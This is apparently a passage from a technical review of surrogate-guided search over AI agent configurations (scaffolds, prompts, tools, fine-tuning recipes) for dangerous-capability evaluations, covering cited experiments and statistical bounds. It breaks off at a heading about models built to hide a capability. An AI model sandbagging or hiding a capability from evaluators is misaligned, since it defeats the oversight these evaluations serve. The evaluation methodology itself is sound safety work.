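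Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled test, with three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks and two runs of each combination. The simplest scaffold couldn't recover from errors. Another compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the most elaborate one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. The published scores from the two experiments imply these standard deviations, in points:

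| Source of variation | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the scaffold | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Average effect of the model | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The first two rows mostly reflect what the researchers chose to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with similar leaderboard scores and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate, so the scaffold was bound to matter more than the model. The interaction, which determines how well a simple surrogate can perform, is about the same size in both experiments.

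In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' test, every model improved with each more elaborate scaffold, gaining 8.5 to 13 points in total. They count six changes of rank in nine comparisons as a sign of interaction, but very small differences can change the order of nearly equal models. If repeated runs of a task have a variance of 0.09, as in the earlier example, noise alone would produce an apparent interaction of about 1.4 points.

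Noise explains little of the interaction between models and scaffolds in Dan and colleagues' results. Most of the interaction comes from Inkling, which solved 84% of the tasks in a scaffold called Pi and 92% in OpenCode. Pi was the best scaffold for GLM-5.3 by a small margin, and the worst for Kimi K3. Adding the average effects of Inkling and Pi predicts a score of 86.8% for the pair, which is 2.7 points too high. An error of that size would rarely change an evaluator's conclusions.

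The scaffolds differed more in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The choice of scaffold could therefore affect the score more under a tight token budget than it did here.

### Effects that differ between models

A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three scaffolds. Across 60,112 scored answers, the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance. Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than 1 point, and the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. But on questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama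 4's by 18.8.

Gringras found a likely cause of the average loss. Map-reduce splits a question among several copies of the model, and most copies never see the multiple-choice options. On three sets of questions, removing the options changed scores by 5 to 20 points, although some of that may come from scoring the two formats differently. A surrogate could use whether the copies see the options as an input, which would be more informative than the scaffold's name. But that input wouldn't explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions, so a surrogate fitted to one would still predict the wrong direction for the other.

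The evidence from coding agents is less dramatic. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave four models 58 chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by earlier ones. Replacing mini-swe-agent with any of three other scaffolds did not raise any model's completion rate. The differences ranged from zero to a loss of 29.3 points, and 7 of the 12 confidence intervals included zero. Changing the scaffold left the verdict the same on 67–90% of the chains.

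The 29.3-point loss came from GLM-5.3-Flash, which broke working code far more often in the other three scaffolds than in mini-swe-agent. The order of the scaffolds varied among the other models. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the most in Codex CLI (13.8 points), while GPT-5.6 lost the most in Pi (15.5 points). Some of that difference may be due to chance, because each chain was attempted only once.

Such patterns are hard to confirm with small experiments. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 15 tasks for each combination. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points, or four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance in outcomes and the model 0.8%.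 But if neither had an effect and all 180 outcomes were independent, chance would still give about 1.7% and 1.1% on average. The researchers found no significant differences between scaffolds and treat the figures only as estimates.

Their main experiment shows more clearly how an interaction can arise. The agent has to download records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit the result. In one scaffold, the program handles the retries, duplicates and submission, and all seven models submitted identical, correct data. In another, the model must do this work itself. On the task with duplicates, four models still scored perfectly over five runs, but GPT-4o scored 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

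The weakest models scored zero without the program's help, while the strongest scored just as well without it. An evaluator who knows what a scaffold does, and what the model can do without it, could predict this kind of interaction. Because of this interaction, trials on last year's model may overstate how much a scaffold will help this year's.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

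Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured these interactions on a larger scale, using 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They define inter-scaffold reliability, which describes how far two scaffolds would agree about the differences between models:

reliability = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n)

M is the variance in the models' average ability, T the variance due to their strengths on particular tasks, S the interaction between model and scaffold, E the remaining noise and n the number of tasks. A reliability of 1 means changing the scaffold preserves the differences between models, and 0 means results in one scaffold don't help predict results in the other.

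The estimate was 0.85 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95) for CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming benchmark, and 0.15 (0.004 to 0.58) for Online-Mind2Web, which tests web navigation. Both estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores while solving different tasks.

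Using more tasks shrinks T/n and E/n but leaves S unchanged. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most about 0.10. Longer trials measure each tested configuration more precisely but give little information about an untested scaffold.

The evaluator in the example starts from one base model, so these results are most relevant to whether they can reuse old trials. But each of the 18 recipes turns that model into a slightly different one. If fine-tuning changes a model as much as switching to another model does, the best scaffold could vary from recipe to recipe. None of these experiments combined scaffolds with fine-tuning recipes, so we can only guess how much a scaffold's effect depends on the recipe.

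### Tools and instructions

Some tools seem to have similar effects across models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite coding results in which adding a search agent called WarpGrep raised several models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. But adding tools doesn't always help. They also cite an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its tools were cut from 15 to 2. A surrogate's inputs should therefore include which tools a configuration has, since their number alone could be misleading.

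Prompts and scaffolds can reinforce each other. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems by writing prompts for a smaller model and seeing how the judge scored the resulting poems. Two changes together roughly doubled Opus's final score. One was a prompt with advice on how to explore and a statement that high scores were possible. The other was a handoff in which a fresh copy of Opus took over whenever the current one tried to finish, starting with the saved prompt, the earlier results and a summary. Each change helped by itself, and the prompt seemed to make the handoff more effective.

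Frequently compressing the agent's context was about as effective as the handoff, but forcing the agent to continue was less effective. One scaffold didn't let the agent finish until it had used 95% of the scores available to it, and the agent used them up on large batches of old prompts. A surrogate that grouped this scaffold with the handoff, because both make the agent continue, would predict too high a score for the scaffold.

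### Models that predict an agent's score

In *AgentSwift*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict an agent's performance from a description of its design and task. A design consists of a workflow, which sets the order of calls to the language model, and choices of memory, tools and planning. They tested 220 agents to get training and test data. The first agents came from a covering array, a list in which every pair of options occurs at least once. They used a Gaussian process with an overlap kernel to choose the rest, seeking high scores in half of each batch and low scores in the other half, so that the data also included designs that fail.

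They then fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict these results. Its predictions explained 81–83% of the variance in held-out scores, depending on the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.90. GPT-4o, given examples of earlier results, explained 48%. Li, Li and colleagues report that their predictor also beat the alternatives on a benchmark outside its training data, after they adapted it with 30 results from that benchmark.

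This is the best evidence here that agent designs have a learnable pattern, but the held-out set contained only about 22 results, so the 95% interval for the rank correlation is wide, roughly 0.77 to 0.96. The typical error was 7 to 8 points, which is small enough to rule out poor designs but too large to choose between two good ones.

Differences in difficulty between tasks probably explain only a small part of the fit. The reported errors imply that the held-out scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Li, Li and colleagues also tested nine hand-built agents, whose average score on each of the seven benchmarks ranged from 35% to 54%, with a standard deviation of only 6 points. A more likely problem is that some designs fail almost completely, as two of the hand-built agents did on travel planning, where they scored below 5%. Predicting such failures explains a lot of the variance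 in scores but doesn't help to find the best design.

The data requirement is also a problem for an evaluator with 60 trials. A covering array for the example needs at least 8 × 18 = 144 trials, because every tool set has to occur with every recipe. Li, Li and colleagues limited each search to 60 agents, but that limit didn't include their 220 labelled results.

Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification*, had less success predicting the results of agents that operate microscopes. They recorded 1,949 runs of 105 configurations on 53 tests, varying the language model, the number of agents, the documents available to them and other settings. They used a random forest to predict whether a run would pass, and measured its predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction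 than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.78 for new configurations on known tests and 0.55 for known configurations on new tests.

The forest's inputs included which test each run used, and this was its strongest predictor, so its AUC of 0.78 doesn't show that it could rank configurations. Suppose every configuration passes half of the tests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A model given only which tests are easy would have an AUC of 0.90, although it has no information about the configurations.

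Johnson and Abshire also used the surrogate to choose configurations for further testing. The best of these was a single agent with a heavily reduced set of documents. But a simple agent with no documents did about as well on the 53 tests, so the search may have found nothing much better than a sensible default.

If an evaluator has a fixed set of tasks, the relevant test of a surrogate is how well it predicts a new configuration's average score over those tasks. Knowing which tasks are hard gives no advantage on this test. Predictions for new tasks matter when the evaluator wants to use the best configuration on problems that resemble a real threat more closely than the benchmark does. The result of 0.55 suggests the evaluator would have to test configurations again on those problems.

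Engineers have a similar problem with configurable software, where options can also depend on each other. The earlier comparison of software systems found that prediction gets harder as the landscape becomes more rugged. Engineers can often measure a program's speed thousands of times and see how rugged the landscape is, but an evaluator with 60 noisy scores may not be able to tell a rugged landscape from a smooth one measured with error.

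### Fine-tuning settings

The 18 recipes have been unordered labels so far, but a recipe is itself a set of choices:

| Setting | Type | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning or an adapter | category | always |
| Learning rate | number, on a log scale | always |
| Epochs (passes over the data) | whole number | always |
| Source of the training data | category | always |
| Amount of training data | number, on a log scale | always |
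| Adapter rank | whole number, on a log scale | with an adapter |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. A simple case shows why a log scale suits it. If the loss is a quadratic function of one weight, with curvature c, then after T steps of gradient descent at learning rate η,

remaining error = |1 − ηc|ᵀ × starting error

With c = 1 and 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.001 leaves 90% of the error, 0.01 leaves 37% and 0.1 leaves almost none. Learning rates are therefore better compared by ratio than by difference. A learning rate above 2/c increases the error at every step. At 2.1, the error grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

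A language model's loss is far more complicated, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a higher score on the evaluator's tasks. But the formula suggests that a Gaussian process should use the logarithm of the learning rate, and that diverged runs should be handled separately. If the evaluator scores diverged runs as zero and fits one surrogate to all the runs, the surrogate will smooth over the boundary between stable and diverged runs and underestimate good recipes close to it.

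When ηc is small, the remaining error is approximately exp(−ηcT), so the learning rate η and the number of steps T affect it only through their product. Halving the learning rate and doubling the epochs therefore roughly cancel. A surrogate that takes this product as an input doesn't have to learn the interaction from trials. This pattern breaks down when the model starts to memorise its training data, because further epochs may then lower its score on new tasks.

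An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r has r(d + k) trainable numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 and one of rank 16 has twice as many. An adapter of rank 16 can make every change that one of rank 8 can, so the best possible fit to the training data never gets worse as the rank rises. The benefit should level off once the adapter can represent what can be learned from the data. A surrogate could describe this curve with few parameters, although the best learning rate may change with the rank.

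The source of the data has no such curve. Ten thousand command-line sessions and ten thousand chemistry questions are different options, and mixing them in different proportions adds more settings. A recipe may also reveal an ability that no prompt brings out, which would appear as a jump in the scores.

Random seeds in fine-tuning add noise that retesting the same model can't remove. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of an adapter, so training the same recipe with two seeds gives two different models. Suppose scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a single test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The score of one model tested once then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. Averaging four tests of that model lowers it to 2.5, while training four models and averaging one test of each lowers it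 to 1.8. If the evaluator trains each recipe only once, the surrogate can fit differences between seeds as if they were differences between recipes.

### Counting the effects in the example

A model with main effects only, which leaves out all interactions, needs these parameters for the 2,508 configurations:

- 1 parameter for the baseline
- 3 for the prompts
- 2 for the scaffolds
- 7 for the tool sets
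- 2 for planning depth
- 1 for fine-tuning
- 17 for the recipes

That makes 33 parameters, so 60 trials are enough to estimate them if the trials cover all the options. The estimates for recipes would still be rough, because each recipe would have only about three trials.

Allowing every pair of settings to interact adds 306 parameters. The largest group is the 7 × 17 = 119 interactions between tool sets and recipes, followed by 3 × 17 = 51 between prompts and recipes. Some pairs add none, such as scaffold and planning depth, which can't interact because planning depth exists in only one scaffold. The full model has 339 parameters, more than five times the number of trials, and many different sets of values would fit the same 60 scores perfectly.

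Describing recipes and tool sets by their components reduces the number of parameters. Suppose the 18 recipes combine three learning rates, three adapter ranks and two datasets, and the eight tool sets are all the combinations of three optional tools. The main effects then take five parameters for the recipe settings and three for the tools. This reduces the total for a model with only main effects from 33 parameters to 17. With all pairwise interactions, including those between learning rate and rank and those between tools, the total falls from 339 to 118, which is still about twice the number of trials.

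A Gaussian process can constrain its estimates of these parameters. A kernel that combines sums and products builds in the assumption that most interactions are moderate, so the estimates move away from zero only as far as the trials justify. Small trees do something similar by starting with few splits. This works well if the interactions resemble those in Dan and colleagues' experiment, where ignoring them lost a few points, but badly if an untested pair behaves like map-reduce with Llama 4. With 60 trials, most pairs of tool set and recipe are untested.

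The evaluator can also decide in advance which interactions to test. Letting the overall effect of fine-tuning depend on the scaffold adds 2 parameters, which the evaluator can estimate by including enough trials with and without fine-tuning. Letting each recipe have its own scaffold effects adds another 34. An evaluator who knows that only the command-line recipes teach the model to use a scaffold could group those recipes and estimate one shared interaction for each scaffold.

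## Whether surrogate-guided search beats simpler search

Even a surrogate that predicts scores fairly well may not be worth using, because simpler searches are often good enough. The simplest is random search, which tests configurations drawn at random and keeps the best. If it tests 60 of 2,508 configurations, it has a 45% chance of testing at least one of the best 25 and a 95% chance of testing at least one of the best 125.

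This limits how much a surrogate can add. If true scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 60 random configurations is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of all 2,508 is about 3.5 above it. Even a search that always found the best configuration would gain only about 1.2 standard deviations over random search. That is 12 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but less than 4 if it is 3. The possible gain is larger if a few configurations score far above the rest, but a surrogate may have trouble predicting those.

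### Categorical and mixed problems outside language models

Dreczkowski, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2023) ran a large comparison of surrogates for such problems in *Framework and Benchmarks for Combinatorial and Mixed-variable Bayesian Optimization*. They separated search methods into parts, such as the kernel and the local search region, and recombined these into 48 methods for six categorical tasks and 24 for four tasks that also had numerical settings. The tasks included designing antibodies, simplifying circuits and tuning machine-learning models. Each search had 200 trials, the first 20 of them random. The methods were compared by rank, so the results show which ones tended to finish ahead but not by how much.

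On the categorical tasks, the overlap kernel, CASMOPOLITAN's exponential version of it and two other kernels did about equally well. The diffusion kernel from COMBO did significantly worse, even though Doumont and colleagues later proved that it is the same as CASMOPOLITAN's kernel. The difference may come from how the programs fit the kernel, since the COMBO surrogate combines ten models. On the mixed tasks, the best kernel described each configuration by how many settings it shared with each of several reference configurations.

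Restricting the search to a region around the best configuration, as CASMOPOLITAN does, helped on average in both groups. But most of these search spaces were far larger than the evaluator's. The antibody task, for example, had 11 positions with 20 options each, which gives about 200 trillion possible sequences.

Dreczkowski and colleagues also ran searches without a surrogate. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters good configurations, beat every Bayesian method at designing RNA sequences. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, beat every Bayesian method on antibodies. On a third task, simple methods matched the best Bayesian ones. Bayesian methods won on the other seven tasks, but only the two best new combinations, and none of the published methods for categorical problems, had a significantly better average rank than both the genetic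 algorithm and simulated annealing. The comparison included no tree-based surrogates, so it doesn't help an evaluator choose between trees and Gaussian processes.

### Choosing from a fixed list of prompts

Schneider and colleagues compared HbBoPs, their Gaussian process with learned prompt features, with eight other methods on ten tasks. They used Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all far weaker than today's best models. Each search chose from 250 prompts and could ask the model as many questions as it would take to test 25 prompts in full. In the table, an error of 0 means the search found the best of the 250 prompts for the test questions, and 1 means it found the worst.

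| Method | Surrogate | Drops poor prompts early | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | none | no | 0.214 |
| Standard Bayesian optimization | Gaussian process on raw embeddings | no | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2 | TPE | no | 0.198 |
| EASE | neural network | no | 0.195 |
| Bayesian optimization with shortened embeddings | Gaussian process | no | 0.192 |
| Bayesian optimization with priors for many dimensions | Gaussian process | no | 0.185 |
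| TRIPLE-SH | none | yes | 0.159 |
| TRIPLE-GSE | regression models | yes | 0.158 |
| HbBoPs | Gaussian process on learned features | yes | 0.150 |

A standard Gaussian process on raw embeddings was hardly better than random search. TRIPLE-SH, which has no surrogate, tests every prompt on a few questions, drops the worse half, tests the rest on more questions and repeats. It still beat every method that used a surrogate but tested each prompt in full. HbBoPs did slightly better than TRIPLE-SH at the end, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its advantage was clearer after a quarter of the budget, when its error was 24% lower than TRIPLE-SH's.

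HbBoPs uses both a surrogate and early dropping. To measure what the surrogate adds, Schneider and colleagues kept the testing schedule but chose the prompts at random. On the questions used for the search, the surrogate reduced the error by 21% at half the budget and 31% at the end. The final reduction is small in absolute terms, from about 0.042 (inferred from the 31%) to 0.029. If the best and worst prompts were 40 points apart, the surrogate would have gained about half a point.

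HbBoPs' error was 0.029 on the search questions but 0.150 on new ones. Most of its remaining test error occurred because the best prompt for one set of questions often isn't the best for another, a problem that a better search over the same questions wouldn't fix.

### What early dropping saves

Hyperband, the schedule in HbBoPs, needs fewer answers because it drops weaker prompts early. With 80 questions, one round can test eight prompts on 10 questions, the best four on 20, the best two on 40 and the winner on all 80. If the program reuses earlier answers, this takes 80 + 40 + 40 + 40 = 200 answers, equivalent to testing 2.5 prompts in full instead of eight. Other rounds start with fewer prompts and more questions per prompt, in case 10 questions are too few to identify the good prompts.

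This works less well on the hard tasks common in tests of dangerous capabilities. A configuration that solves 10% of tasks has a 35% chance of solving none of the first ten, and one that solves 5% has a 60% chance, so the early rounds would often have no successes to compare. Early dropping also doesn't reduce the amount of fine-tuning, because the evaluator has to finish training a model with a recipe before testing it on even one task.

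### Why MIPRO gains little from its surrogate

MIPRO is the prompt optimizer in DSPy, a framework for building programs from calls to language models. It first prepares a list of instructions and a list of example sets, then uses TPE to choose which instruction to combine with which set. TPE receives only each item's position in its list, so it can't use similarities between the items' texts.

In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, MIPROv2 chose from 5 instructions and 50 example sets. Its 25 trials let it test each instruction five times on average, but at most half of the example sets. TPE could therefore learn which instructions worked but not much about the examples. That may explain why it scored only slightly better than random search (0.198 against 0.214, where lower is better).

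The evaluator's example is more favourable, because most of its settings have few options, although the 18 recipes would still cause the same difficulty.

### Writing new prompts

ReElicit provides a more direct test of the surrogate. In this method, a language model names the features for a Gaussian process and writes prompts to match the process's targets. Lin and colleagues ran it on ten tasks with 30 prompts per search, and repeated each search 30 times. On every task, ReElicit's average final score was the highest or not significantly below the highest.

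They compared it with four methods without a surrogate, all limited to one overall score per prompt. APE asks a language model for new prompts without showing it any scores, while OPRO shows it earlier prompts and their scores. PromptBreeder alters and combines good prompts, and a version of TextGrad has the model criticise the best prompt before improving it. Averaging the reported final scores over the ten tasks gives:

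| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReElicit | 58.8% |
| APE | 57.3% |
| OPRO | 56.8% |
| TextGrad-style | 55.1% |
| PromptBreeder | 54.0% |

APE came closest to ReElicit, although it doesn't use the scores to decide what to sample next. It is much like random search, except that a language model chooses the samples. About a third of ReElicit's lead over APE comes from one task, evaluating logical expressions.

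Lin and colleagues also replaced the acquisition function with random targets in the same feature space. The language model still named the features, wrote the prompts and revised them. Final accuracy fell by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.0. Removing the revisions lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The surrogate's choice of targets helps, but by less than a point on average. The random version still seems to have used the Gaussian process to pick the features, so the surrogate's full contribution could be larger.

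The small gain makes sense in a space with only two or three features. After the first five prompts, 25 random targets cover a two-dimensional space fairly well. An acquisition function could help more in a larger space, but the surrogate would also need more data.

Lin and colleagues didn't count the extra calls to the language model that names features and writes prompts. These could reach about 120 in the last round, while testing five prompts takes 1,250 to 2,500 calls to the model under test. For an evaluator whose trials cost thousands of dollars each, the extra calls would hardly matter.

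### Random search with information about errors

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, MIPROv2 did far worse than a method they call random search. In each of that method's ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the best prompt so far and a summary of its errors, then wrote three new versions. The program tested all three and kept the best if it improved on the old one.

| Method | Financial formulas | Entity labels |
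|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| MIPROv2 | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| GEPA | 71.5% | 73.5% |
| Random search with error summaries | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Genetic algorithm with error summaries | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% |

A gap of 16 points on the formulas is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the surrogate failed. MIPROv2's surrogate learned only from scores, while the random search also had summaries of what went wrong. A summary might show, for instance, that the model keeps using the wrong units, and the next prompt can then correct this. MIPROv2 also had to choose from instructions prepared in advance, so it couldn't add a rule that none of them contained. Zhu and colleagues don't state how many trials MIPROv2 had or which model wrote its instructions.

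GEPA's result suggests how much these other differences matter. GEPA uses a language model to criticise and revise its prompts, and it scored only 2 points above MIPROv2 on the formulas and 14 below the random search. Neither GEPA nor the random search has a surrogate, so a surrogate can't explain the 14-point gap between them.

When the methods had the same writer, the same budget and information about errors, the choice of search strategy made little difference. SAGE, in which several agents write and run code to diagnose errors, led on the formulas. The random search led on entity labels and the genetic algorithm on AppWorld. The three were never more than 2 points apart.

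A fair test would add a surrogate to the random search. Claude could write 12 new prompts per round, and the surrogate could choose three to test. This might not help much if all 12 are small revisions of the same prompt. A surrogate with an embedding-based kernel would place them at similar distances from their parent and predict similar scores, unless earlier trials had shown which kinds of revision work.

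### Workflows with conditional settings

*Cognify* (He, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2025) searches over whole workflows, which are programs that combine several calls to language models, tools and databases. It can split a step into smaller ones, run several copies of it, change its model or code, or add examples and reasoning instructions to its prompt. Many of these settings are conditional, because a new step has its own model and prompt to choose.

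Cognify uses TPE in layers. It picks a structure, searches the other settings within it, then gives more trials to the structures that did well. On a task of turning questions into database queries, a single layer did best with 16 trials, two layers with 64 and three with 128. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an evaluator with 60 trials could choose the scaffold in an outer search and the remaining settings in an inner one. With far fewer trials, searching all the settings together would be better.

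With 64 trials each, Cognify scored 99% at sorting words, compared with 42% for DSPy. On code generation the scores were 91% and 87%. But Cognify can rewrite code and DSPy can't, and He and colleagues attribute most of these improvements to the rewriting. An ordinary program can sort words without mistakes, so the sorting result has more to do with the options Cognify had than with how it searched them.

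He and colleagues also tested all 4,096 configurations in a grid for a question-answering workflow, then ran Cognify for 128 trials. They compared the configurations from each search whose accuracy could not be improved without raising cost. Cognify missed only one of the grid's and found five new ones. The grid was complete, so the extra five probably come from noise or from examples that Cognify added during its search. They report no random search for comparison. A random search of 128 configurations would have a 73% chance of testing at least one of the best 41.

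### Tuning one stage at a time

An evaluator could also tune one setting at a time, keeping the best value for each before moving to the next. In *RAG-Stack*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain why this can fail in retrieval pipelines, which find relevant passages and give them to a language model. They found that retrieving more passages could raise or lower answer quality, depending on how long the passages were and whether the pipeline compressed them.

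Suppose a pipeline scores 0.50 with 3 passages and 0.45 with 10. Adding a reranker, a model that sorts the passages by relevance, raises the first score to 0.51 and the second to 0.60. A search that tunes the number of passages first will settle on 3, then add the reranker and stop at 0.51, while searching over both settings together can find 0.60.

RAG-Stack uses Bayesian optimization over all the stages, with extra measurements of how well each stage worked. With equal numbers of trials, its best trade-offs between quality and speed covered 52.5% more area than those of earlier search methods on one dataset, and 153.2% more on another. These figures don't show how much the answers improved, because faster speed alone can enlarge the area. For example, a configuration with a quality of 0.6 and a speed of 0.5, both on a scale from 0 to 1, covers an area of 0.30. Raising only the speed to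 0.75 increases that area by 50%. The surrogate may also not account for all of the gain, since RAG-Stack learns from the stage measurements too.

In the evaluator's example, tuning one setting at a time from a fine-tuned configuration with the planning scaffold takes only 33 trials, one for the baseline and one for each of the 32 possible single changes. Without noise or interactions between settings, this would find the best configuration and leave 27 trials unused.

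Noise makes a surrogate more attractive even when there are no interactions. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two prompts tried once each has a standard error of about 7 points. A surrogate can use all 60 trials to compare prompts because it can adjust for the other settings. With 15 trials per prompt, the standard error of the difference could fall to about 1.8 points, or somewhat more because the surrogate must also estimate the effects of the other settings.

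### A more accurate surrogate can choose worse

To find the best configuration, a surrogate has to rank the top configurations correctly. A low average error doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two surrogates predict the scores of five untested configurations:

| Configuration | True score | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
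| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Surrogate A has an average error of 0.016, and surrogate B has an average error of 0.156. But if the evaluator tests only the configuration with the highest prediction, it tests configuration 2 when using A and configuration 1, which is better, when using B. A is very accurate on configurations 4 and 5, but nobody would choose them. Much of the good fit of AgentSwift's predictor may likewise come from identifying agents that fail almost completely.

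A more accurate surrogate still tends to improve the search. Dreczkowski and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes with different kernels to the first 150 trials of a genetic algorithm and measured how well they predicted the last 50. Searches that used the better-predicting kernels also tended to find better configurations. By its last 50 trials, a genetic algorithm mostly tests variations on good configurations, so this measure depends more on accuracy among good configurations than a test on random ones would. The relationship was weaker when the program looked for the next trial only among close neighbours of good configurations.

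But better prediction made little difference in ReElicit, where naming new features each round raised final accuracy by only 0.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. A less accurate surrogate can even lead to a better search. Zaefferer and Horn found this with a kernel that smoothed over a jump and also smoothed away a misleading local optimum.

An evaluator can check the surrogate's ranking by leaving some trials out of the fit and seeing whether the held-out trials it ranks highest are among those that scored best. With 60 noisy scores this check is rough, because two configurations whose true scores differ by 4 points will often appear in the wrong order when each score has a standard error of 5 points.

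The search also needs a reliable way to pick the best prompt it has tested. Schneider and colleagues found that Hyperband soon stopped improving if it kept the prompt with the lowest error regardless of how many questions that prompt had been tested on. A prompt that was lucky on ten questions could remain the top choice. They fixed this by comparing only prompts tested on the largest number of questions used so far.

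Even with equal testing, the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Zhu and colleagues measured this when they used SAGE to revise a mental-health chatbot's prompt over eight rounds of trials with users. Combining the measured gains of each round's winner gave a 29.4% increase in the share of users who came back the next day. After they moved each estimate towards the average for all 19 candidates, with the noisiest moved furthest, the increase fell to 13.2%. An evaluator comparing two search methods should therefore retest each winner on new tasks, or the method that tried more configurations may look better because it had more chances to get lucky.

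## What a surrogate can say about configurations nobody tested

A search succeeds once the evaluator has tested one good configuration, even if the surrogate was wrong about the others. But a claim that no dangerous configuration remains requires accurate predictions for every configuration left untested. For example, if a score above 0.80 counted as dangerous and all 60 trials scored lower, the evaluator would still have to rely on the surrogate's predictions for the 2,448 configurations that nobody will test.

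Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, use a flat function to show that proving a score is the best possible can take many more trials than finding it. If every configuration has the same score, the first trial finds the best score, but proving that it is the best requires trials throughout the space to rule out a "hidden bump" elsewhere.

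### How one low score creates confidence

Before any trials, the Gaussian process in the example gives every configuration a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The threshold of 0.80 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so each configuration has about a 0.6% chance of truly exceeding it. If a neighbour with a correlation of 0.75 then scores 0.10, the configuration's mean falls to 0.18 and its standard deviation to 0.148. That puts the threshold 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and lowers the probability to about 0.0015%, or one in 69,000.

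Most of that confidence comes from the correlation, which the evaluator assumed or estimated from a few trials. The last column below is based on the assumption that each of the 2,448 untested configurations has one such neighbour.

| Correlation with the neighbour | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 0.80 | Expected number above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62% | 15 |
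| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22% | 5.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.059% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.0015% | 0.04 |

If the kernel assigns a correlation of 0.75 to unrelated scores, the evaluator expects no dangerous configurations when there are probably about 15.

The evaluator may get little warning of this from the scores. With fixed kernel settings, a Gaussian process's standard deviation depends on which configurations the evaluator tested, not on how they scored. Two configurations that the kernel treats as neighbours could score 0.10 and 0.60 without widening any interval. Refitting the kernel can correct the error, but only if the trials include enough such pairs.

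The calculation also assumes that the normal distribution is accurate far from its mean. Suppose 0.6% of configurations, scattered at random, bring out an ability that the others don't show. A low score nearby would be almost no evidence about whether a given configuration is one of them, even if all the other scores varied smoothly.

### A claim that needs no smoothness

Random sampling supports a weaker claim that doesn't require a kernel. If a share p of the configurations exceeds the threshold, the chance that 60 independent random draws all fall below it is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%. An evaluator whose 60 random trials all fall below the threshold can say with 95% confidence that at most about 4.9% of the 2,508 configurations, or 122, exceed it.

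This bound assumes measurement without error. If a test detected a dangerous configuration only 80% of the time, the bound would rise to 6.1%, or 153 configurations.

The method is poor at finding rare peaks. If only 5 configurations exceed the threshold, 60 random trials miss all of them about 89% of the time. It takes about 1,130 trials to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one configuration exceeds the threshold, the same chance requires 2,383 trials, which is 95% of the list.

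Trials that the surrogate chose don't count towards the bound. In the search described at the start, only the first 12 trials were random, and 12 low scores bring the bound down only to 22%, or 554 configurations. The bound also covers only the evaluator's own list, not a prompt or tool that somebody else might invent. A share of 4.9% doesn't mean a 4.9% chance of harm, because an attacker would look for the best configuration instead of drawing one at random.

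### Models built to hide a capability

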